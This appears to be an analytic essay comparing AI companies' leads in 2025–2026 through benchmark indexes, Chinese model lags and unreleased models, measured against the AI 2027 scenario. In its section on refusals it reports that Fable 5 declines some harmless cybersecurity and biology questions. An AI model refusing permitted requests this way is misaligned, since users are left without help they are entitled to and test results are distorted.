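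Those seven months are the longest catch-up lag in the period and the best evidence for a lead as large as OpenBrain's, but they depend on a difference of 0.15 points. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 84 days after o3, and Epoch's September table gives it 146.91 against o3's 147.06. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.93 at the end of September, and Gemini 3 Pro became the first rival to pass 147.06 on 18 November. But in the edition of the table that Epoch published in early summer 2026, o3 and Grok 4 both score 147.10, which shortens the lag from 216 days to 84. Neither model had been retrained, and they may not have been retested. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, and explains that values can shift slightly when it adds new models and test results, even for models with no new data.

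Other lags in the list also differ between editions. GPT-5.2 Pro's lag is 126 days in the September table, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 points below it, but 56 days in the earlier edition, where Opus 4.6 was nearly a point ahead. GPT-5.3 Codex's lag is 112 days in the September table and 70 in the earlier edition. The earlier edition does not always give a shorter lag. In that edition Fable 5 was 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so by its scores Anthropic had not yet caught up with OpenAI's April model.

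Another problem is that a record score is the hardest level for a rival to match. Google's June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro got within 1.2 points of o3 after 50 days, but the table doesn't count this. An alternative is to take every level between o1's 142.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, find how long the second company took to reach it after the first, and average these lags, weighting each by how much of the scale it covers. For example, a rival needed 50 days for levels up to 145.8 and 84 days for the next levels, up to 146.9. The small score differences that determine the record-by-record lags have little effect on this average.

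The average is 62 days, or two months. It varies a good deal over the period:

| When a company first reached the levels | Average days until a rival did |
|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | 49 |
| June–October 2025 | 106 |
| November–December 2025 | 38 |
| February–April 2026 | 67 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a lead of 0–2 months for the end of 2025, and 38 days is well within that range. The average over the whole period is at the top of their range. The summer of 2025 was an exception, when OpenAI was about three and a half months ahead, mainly because nobody matched GPT-5 for 103 days. That lead is near the bottom of AI 2027's range of 3–9 months. A forecaster looking at the industry in October 2025 could have thought that a single leading company had emerged on AI 2027's schedule, as OpenBrain does in the scenario. Two months later, Google had passed OpenAI and OpenAI had retaken the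 lead.

These figures are measured from release dates, although OpenAI showed an early version of o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing the model.

Different rivals did the catching up at different times. Anthropic started well behind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its score in September 2025, 166 days after OpenAI had passed that level. The delay fell to 109 days for Opus 4.5 in November and 56 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It then rose to 70 days in April and 84 in May, before Fable 5 put Anthropic in front.

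Google led in November 2025 but then fell behind. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro of February 2026 was 70 days behind OpenAI. For the next six months, Google's only entries in Epoch's table are its smaller, cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite models and its small open-weight Gemma. The best of these, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 on 13 August, a level OpenAI had passed 161 days earlier. By then Google was about as far behind as OpenBrain's rivals are in AI 2027, but it trailed two companies instead of one. This fits Newman's description of a race between OpenAI and Anthropic better than Harms's description of three companies side by side, although Harms's was fair for late 2025.

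### What other tests find

Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. The index could therefore underrate models from Anthropic, which focuses heavily on coding. METR's software-based time horizons are more favourable to the company.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 320 minutes, though both score 150 on the ECI. Opus 4.6, which METR puts at about 12 hours, came out on 5 February 2026, the same day GPT-5.3 Codex took the ECI record for OpenAI. By April, according to Globaia, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview had the longest horizon, at roughly 17 hours. So Anthropic led on long software tasks in months when OpenAI led on the ECI, which agrees with the insiders' view of that winter in Newman's account.

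The size of Anthropic's lead on this measure is hard to work out. Opus 4.5's horizon is one and a half times GPT-5's, or 0.58 of a doubling. At Globaia's doubling time of 129 days, that difference equals 75 days of progress. But Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, and at that pace OpenAI would have made more than 75 days of progress in the meantime. A company whose new model is compared with a rival's older one may therefore appear to lead only because it released last. METR's measure is not useful for the latest models, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

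Epoch's index, the ECI, and METR's time horizon differ on which company was ahead at a given moment, but they give nearly the same rate of progress for converting scores into months. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, five points take 130 days, almost exactly Globaia's doubling time.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On 9 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first on this index with 53 points each, and were also tied on the company's index of coding agents. Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable on the first index and 60% as much on the second, so a customer might reasonably have said that OpenAI was ahead. On capability alone, the gap was zero, compared with 1.7 months on the ECI.

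The index changed often that autumn, and only scores from the same version can be compared. SentiSense reported 61 for Astra and 66 for Fable 5.1, a clear lead for Anthropic, whereas Artificial Analysis had a tie. A later page from Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra 57. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 ranked first among 74 models in November, with a score of 65. That is four, eight or twelve points ahead of Astra, depending on which of Astra's three scores is used. Globaia had used the index for its chart of the race but dropped it in November, because version 5 had new scores only for the newest models.

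OpenAI's most impressive result of the year was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that score with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of what it had done. With the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare companies, Astra scored 62.7%, more than twice the 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had scored in July.

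Even then, ARC-AGI-3 scores are weak evidence of how many months ahead a company was. The best score was about 0.5% in March 2026, and Anthropic had raised it to 30% four months later. Opus 5 was six weeks older than Astra, and at that pace a 30-point gap could be six weeks' progress. A lead on one test can also reflect what a developer chose to train for. Epoch similarly says its own index may overestimate models optimised for particular benchmarks.

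OpenAI also had a large lead in mathematics. In its launch figures for Astra, which the software company Vellum reproduced, the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. The tier has only about 40 problems, so the gap is about four problems. A better model than Astra would have almost nothing left to solve, so the test can't measure much of a lead at the top. Vellum also notes that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development, which is a reason for caution even though Epoch runs it.

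### Refusals and launch-day scores

Anthropic's strongest public models are difficult to test fairly because of their safeguards. Fable 5 declines some questions about cybersecurity and biology, including harmless ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface received only a refusal in these cases. They could count the task as a failure, which makes Fable 5 look worse than it is. They could also let the system try again with Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, but the score then reflects both models. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index.

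The problem affects one of Anthropic's best results. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. That was more than seven points above the next model. Refusals or switches to the older model affected 9% of the tasks, so how a tester handles them could in principle change the score by more than Fable 5's lead. Fable 5 probably still ranked first, because refusals are more likely to have lowered its score than raised it, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On the ECI, where Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, a few refusals could decide the order.

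Some of the scores in Epoch's index come from the companies' own reports, and Epoch acknowledges that a company may choose scores that make its model look good. It tries to reduce this bias by running many tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also requires at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a general score. In the first days after a launch, though, most of the available scores often come from the company itself.

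In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* described Fable 5.2 as setting "a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Eight days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented GPT-6.2 Astra as "a new standard for professional work", and OpenAI also called it the best model in the world for scientists. Each company had test results to support its claim.

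Anthropic's models were strongest in coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, because GPT-6.2 Astra had not come out yet.

OpenAI preferred Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that takes many steps. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, was therefore 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's November model. OpenAI acknowledged that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks in which another model had taken over. On the ECI,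 Fable 5.2 was several points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

Both companies' figures could be accurate. If so, Anthropic led GPT-6 Astra by several months on Epoch's broad index but had no lead on a test of office work. Neither set of launch results shows whether GPT-6.2 Astra closed the gap on Epoch's index. Google may have been closer than its summer scores suggest. Anthropic's figures for FrontierCode 2.0 include a new Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 41.1%, less than two points behind GPT-6 Astra.

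## How far behind xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers were

xAI came close to the top of Epoch's index once, in the summer of 2025, and fell back afterwards. Meta was about two months behind the leaders in April 2026. The Chinese developers were usually about six months behind, although in the summer of 2026 different tests put the gap anywhere from a few weeks to eight months.

### xAI and Meta

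xAI caught up quickly in 2025. A small version of Grok 3, which it announced in February, scores 141.2 in the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, within two points of o1, the record holder at the time. Grok 4 followed on 9 July. In that table it scores 147.43, slightly more than OpenAI's o3 at 147.27, which would put xAI ahead of o3 for the 29 days until GPT-5 came out. But OpenAI also had o3-pro, which probably kept it in front. Later editions of the index put Grok 4 level with o3 and then 0.15 points below it. The uncertainty intervals of the two models are almost identical, so the fairest description is a tie.

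xAI seems to have needed far more computing power to get there. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training, which it labels speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its equally speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If both are right, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power as OpenAI for a model that scored 2.6 points lower, a gap of just over two months at the usual rate of progress.

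In AI 2027, OpenBrain has both the biggest data centres and the best models. AI 2027 puts the training of OpenBrain's Agent-0 at 10²⁷ operations, twice the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 and 15 times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. xAI was therefore much closer than OpenAI to OpenBrain's scale, but OpenAI had the better model.

xAI's later handover of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, which Newman reads as a sign of weakness, fits this pattern. In Second Thoughts he adds that key staff kept leaving xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI may simply have liked the price, since Newman also writes that rents for older chips were soaring. But Anthropic was then limiting its customers' use of Claude for lack of computing power. If Grok had been in similar demand, xAI would have had little to spare.

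At each of the eight records from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the closest rival model on Epoch's index came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. xAI was therefore among the leaders for a few weeks in 2025, but not in the following year.

Meta's Llama models, up to Llama 4 in 2025, were open-weight, but Meta did not release the weights of their successor, Muse Spark. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 and scores 155.1 in Epoch's May table. Anthropic and OpenAI had both first passed that level on 5 February, so Meta was 62 days behind, about the usual gap between the first and second companies.

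That is better than Newman's dismissal of Meta a few weeks later suggests, although he credited the company with advances in some areas and better-targeted advertising. He was strictly right that Meta had never reached the frontier, since Muse Spark was two months behind, and one good release doesn't show that a company can keep up. But Meta was still ahead of every Chinese developer in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

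### How Epoch gets four months

Most estimates of China's lag are really estimates for open-weight models. This makes little difference for 2026, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, nearly 11 points more than the open-weight model OpenAI released the previous August. The distinction matters more for earlier years, when Meta's Llama models were open-weight and American. This is probably one reason Epoch found an average lag of three months for open-weight models from January 2023 to October 2025, but seven months for Chinese models since 2023.

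Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was, on average, four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, they measured the time since the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

The result depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times, each time from a different random sample of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model could therefore count as caught up even if it was very probably worse. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose from four months to six.

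They also found an average gap of 8 points between the best open model and the best model overall, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The same data thus support lags of four, six and seven months, and four is close to the shortest they allow.

Even the six-month figure may be too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. They add that the index covers only models with enough public results, and the leading American companies don't always release their best models.

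### Five measurements of one model

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with older American models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score on Artificial Analysis's index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

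| Measure | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

All five lags are measured as of the day GLM-5.2 came out, when its lag was shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch's average includes those days, so it would be longer than a release-day figure if both defined catching up the same way.

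The two AISI figures differ because they come from tasks of different lengths. AISI's short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and range from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at every level. The simulated attacks require a model to plan and carry out an entire break-in. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about where Opus 4.5 had. AISI has only a few of these simulations and considers them weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks. But AI systems in AI 2027 are useful as researchers because they can work independently on long tasks, so the seven-month figure may be more relevant.

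AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models had narrowed the gap in cyber skills by June 2026. It warned against assuming that the gap would keep narrowing. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

CAISI's results also support Newman's view that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in use. On SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

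The difference doesn't prove that Z.ai trained its model for the public test, because PortBench may be a harder test that separates models more. But *How far behind are open models?* made a wider comparison and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them may use outside companies to host Chinese models, and a badly hosted copy can perform worse than the original. Bad hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

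Newman's own estimate of eight months is also based on how few customers use Chinese models, even in China, though the models' lower prices ought to attract more. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Newman concedes that buyers may be prejudiced against Chinese models or unaware of them, so low sales are weak evidence of low quality.

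CAISI also arrived at eight months by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports this as the model's overall lag. AISI had put the same model only five months behind on short cyber tasks, but CAISI's measure was broader. *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier* explains that two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on.

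### Kimi K3

A month after GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and some people concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, thought K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

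They had some good evidence. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, less than six weeks before Kimi K3. That gap is the lag by yaroslavvb's method, which counts from the date a closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3 also clearly led Arena's web development ranking, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

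The same article reports that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on that tier in September. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it finished well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI gave Kimi K3's cyber score a wide margin of error because it came from this benchmark alone.

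In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. He noted that all of its published scores came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more text per task than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. He also expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. His estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, but it fits the mixed results better than a lag of a few weeks does. AI research takes more than skill at website design, and strong results elsewhere can keep a model's index score high even when it is weak in mathematics or hacking.

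### The gap in late 2026, and DeepCent

By the autumn, several estimates of the lag were close to six or seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3 in October. That estimate uses a measure, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of how well a model can build attacks on software. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months in working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. For China as a whole, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. These last two estimates may draw on the same data, so they may not be independent.

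The gap may have widened further in November. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, a gap of 18 points. In June, GLM-5.2 had been nine points behind Fable 5. But Artificial Analysis had since changed the index and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Tom's Hardware also mentions a nine-month lag, but this is a projection that depends on how well American companies stop rivals from copying their models' outputs.

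China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a much smaller gap in October, of around 3%, the lowest on record. This is a gap in performance and does not convert directly into months. On Epoch's index, for example, 3% of a score of 162 is about five points, or four months of progress, but that result depends on Epoch's arbitrary choice of zero for its scale.

Chinese developers can also improve fast without getting closer. A developer that matches each American model six months later makes rapid progress but remains six months behind. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations had consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, while people kept describing China as catching up.

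AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, which matches the real gap fairly well. Most real measurements for that summer range from four to eight months. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario counts OpenBrain's unreleased models and most of the real measurements leave unreleased models out. The scenario's two-month lag after the theft of Agent-2 can't be tested yet, because it has no real counterpart.

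China's AI industry was less unified than in AI 2027. In the scenario, the government starts merging the country's AI research around DeepCent in mid-2026. In reality, Z.ai and Moonshot AI took turns having the leading open-weight model. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 led in early April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 later that month, GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July.

### Whether the nearest pursuers were American

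Each time a company set a record on Epoch's index, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, its closest rival was American. The main exception came between records, when DeepSeek's R1 was the closest rival to o1 for five weeks in early 2025. Over the whole period, an American rival took about two months on average to match the leader, and the Chinese developers took about six.

The claim is weaker for companies below the top two. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third, with only Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. In August, Google was more than five months behind on Epoch's index, about as far as the Chinese developers. By late November, Google and Meta were ahead of the Chinese developers again on Artificial Analysis's index.

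OpenAI and Anthropic were almost always each other's closest rivals, except when Google filled that role in 2025. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain's closest rival in the summer of 2027 is DeepCent, a Chinese company.

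## Whether unreleased models hid a larger lead

All of these rankings use models that outsiders could test, so they would be a poor measure of OpenBrain's lead in AI 2027. OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027 and Agent-3 in March but sells neither. The public gets nothing as good as Agent-2 until July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Customers therefore wait about six months for Agent-2's level of ability and more than four for Agent-3's.

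In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had better models than the ones they sold. The longest release delay with a known start and end was three and a half months, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That delay probably hid a real lead in the spring of 2026, but OpenAI had unreleased models too, so the lead was shorter than the delay.

A delay doesn't create a hidden lead by itself. If every company kept its models in-house for two months, the public would see the race two months late but would see the right gaps. The rankings mislead only when one company waits longer than another:

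lead inside the companies = lead in public releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

The difference in how long companies hold models back before release can easily exceed the lead seen in public releases. A company that held a model back for 105 days while its rival released immediately could hide a lead of three and a half months. Only two of the thirteen score gaps on Epoch's index from o1 to Astra were larger than that.

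The table gives the dates for five models. Each delay is measured from the first evidence of the model to its general release. The first date marks the start of widespread internal use only for Mythos Preview, so the delays for Astra and the mathematics model are minimums.

| Model | First evidence | Restricted access | General release | Delay | Comparable rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | Not known | Not planned for "several months" | Several months | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 |
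| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 105 days | GPT-5.5 in hacking, 23 April |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Testers only, for advanced cyber work | From 3 September | At least 33 days | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | Not known | No date given by 6 October | At least 35 days | Not known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 30 September | Not known | Not known | Not known |

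### The olympiad model of July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that the model had received very little training specific to the contest. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said a public release was possible by the end of the year. Alexander Wei, whose team built the model, wrote that OpenAI would not release anything that good at mathematics "for several months" (quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*).

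GPT-5 came out 19 days after the announcement. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog had already inferred that it might be well behind what OpenAI had in-house. GPT-5's release began the period when OpenAI's public lead looked most like OpenBrain's. If OpenAI also had a much better model in reserve, its true lead that summer could have been well within AI 2027's range of 3–9 months.

The olympiad gave outsiders a rare chance to compare unreleased models from two companies. Google DeepMind announced on 21 July that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had won gold with 35 points out of 42, the same score as OpenAI's model. The exam had only six problems, and the two models could have differed a good deal at other work. But OpenAI can't have had this mathematical ability for long, since Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team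 of three began the project only a few months before the contest.

### Mythos Preview and the spring of 2026

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company made an early version widely available for internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage Anthropic's systems. METR tested an early version in March. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave a small group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity.

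The public first got a model of Mythos Preview's class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic also released it to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, without some of the safeguards. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, and another 63 days passed before Fable 5's release. The total of 105 days is close to the four months between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini in AI 2027.

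During those months, the public rankings may have put the wrong company first. GPT-5.4 Pro took Epoch's record on 5 March, scoring about three months ahead of Anthropic's best released model, Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the unreleased Mythos Preview for nine days, and the company describes that model's test scores as a "striking leap" over those of Opus 4.6.

The size of Anthropic's hidden lead depends on when OpenAI had a comparable model. In hacking, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on the British AI Security Institute's cyber range, a set of simulated networks for models to attack. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. OpenAI's own staff must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before that, and Anthropic's lead was shorter by that amount. Anthropic was four weeks ahead if OpenAI's staff had the model for a month before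 release, and had no lead if they had it for two months.

Anthropic's lead in software work was probably longer. Newman wrote in Second Thoughts that Mythos had "smashed records on software development benchmarks", while insiders considered GPT-5.5 the equal of Opus 4.7, a weaker Anthropic model. The next OpenAI model that could have matched Mythos Preview was GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-July, it shared the top two places on Artificial Analysis's index with Fable 5, less than five months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. Five months is an upper limit on the lead because GPT-5.6 Sol was already public by mid-July.

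Even a lead of that size seems unlikely on broader tests. Fable 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored only 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index. If Mythos Preview had been far ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in general ability, Fable 5 should have been too. Refusals may have lowered Fable 5's score, but they would have to have lowered it by several points to hide a three-month lead.

OpenAI also had unreleased models that spring. On 20 February, four days before Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff, OpenAI published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which contained an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. In May, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Neither result provides a score that can be compared with Mythos Preview's, but they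 make it unlikely that Anthropic was the only one of the two companies holding back a better model.

In AI 2027, a hidden model is valuable because it speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic's staff initially reported that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, the company investigated several of these claims and found they did not hold up. Anthropic also concluded that the model was not compressing two years of progress into one, though it was less confident about this than it had been for any earlier model.

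### Astra and a better model behind it

Outsiders first saw what Astra could do on 1 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI credited the results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest category of hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 33 days after the mathematics results and 27 days after the warning.

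Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether Astra was a big jump over Fable and Sol in mathematics. A month later, Astra turned out not to be far ahead in general ability. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out, and Artificial Analysis scored the two models level. Anthropic must also have had Fable 5.1 in-house for some of August, so OpenAI probably had little or no general lead while Astra was unreleased.

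OpenAI already had a stronger model when it released GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who judged the company by Astra in September underestimated it. On 1 September, OpenAI began using the stronger model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It finished checking a solution on 6 September and announced it two days later. In the announcement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

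The solution doesn't show how far OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI ran a group of 10,000 agents, which used about 130 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models write) on the problem. A weaker model might have solved it with that many tokens, and a rival might have had an equally good model but not used so many tokens on one problem.

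Human mathematicians were also close. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the mathematician Martin Hairer, who said everyone expected this to be the next great prize problem to be solved. OpenAI acknowledges that it started after hearing a rumour about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, which it thought had solved Navier–Stokes. The two had actually solved a related problem about frictionless fluids. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed an unreleased research version of one of Anthropic's models among other recent advances in the field, so here too more than one company had an unreleased model.

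OpenAI's October release is better evidence of a large advance. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results. Most came from one fixed procedure, and each took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which OpenAI already sells. So the model's success did not depend on a huge group of agents working on one famous problem. The results are also easier to judge because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it tried. When it published Astra's ten results in August, Willison complained that it had not disclosed how many attempts had failed.

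Even so, outsiders could not repeat the experiment. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advised treating claims about single agents solving problems in one go as unverified until people could test the model. A rival would also have to try the same 4,000 problems before anyone could use the result to estimate the lead in months. A model could be far ahead in mathematics without being far ahead in AI research, which is what counts in AI 2027.

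When OpenAI published the manuscripts on 6 October, it had been using the model for at least 35 days and had set no release date. If GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, came from the same model, OpenAI had used it for at least 77 days before release; if not, the delay was longer. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days after OpenAI's agents started on Navier–Stokes, and Fable scored well above Astra on Epoch's index. OpenAI may have had a real lead during those 69 days, or Anthropic may have had Fable 5.2 internally for most of them.

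Google may have looked weaker than it was. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. Its researchers must have had some version of Argon before then, possibly during the summer, when Google was releasing only smaller models.

### Why companies release early or wait

In early 2026, one of AI 2027's graders agreed with a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that the public waited only about a month for the best coding agents. Mythos Preview's delay of 105 days was much longer. Harms had expected the need to impress investors and staff to keep delays short, and that need still influenced Anthropic and OpenAI.

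The companies publicised the models they withheld. In AI 2027, only the Chinese spies and a small circle of OpenBrain staff and officials know everything Agent-2 can do. OpenAI, by contrast, announced its Navier–Stokes result two days after verifying it. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found weaknesses in cryptography, and a few days later OpenAI published Astra's ten results. "Now it's OpenAI's turn to flex", Willison wrote. A model can impress investors and potential recruits who can't use it, so a company can get some of the benefits of a release while withholding the model.

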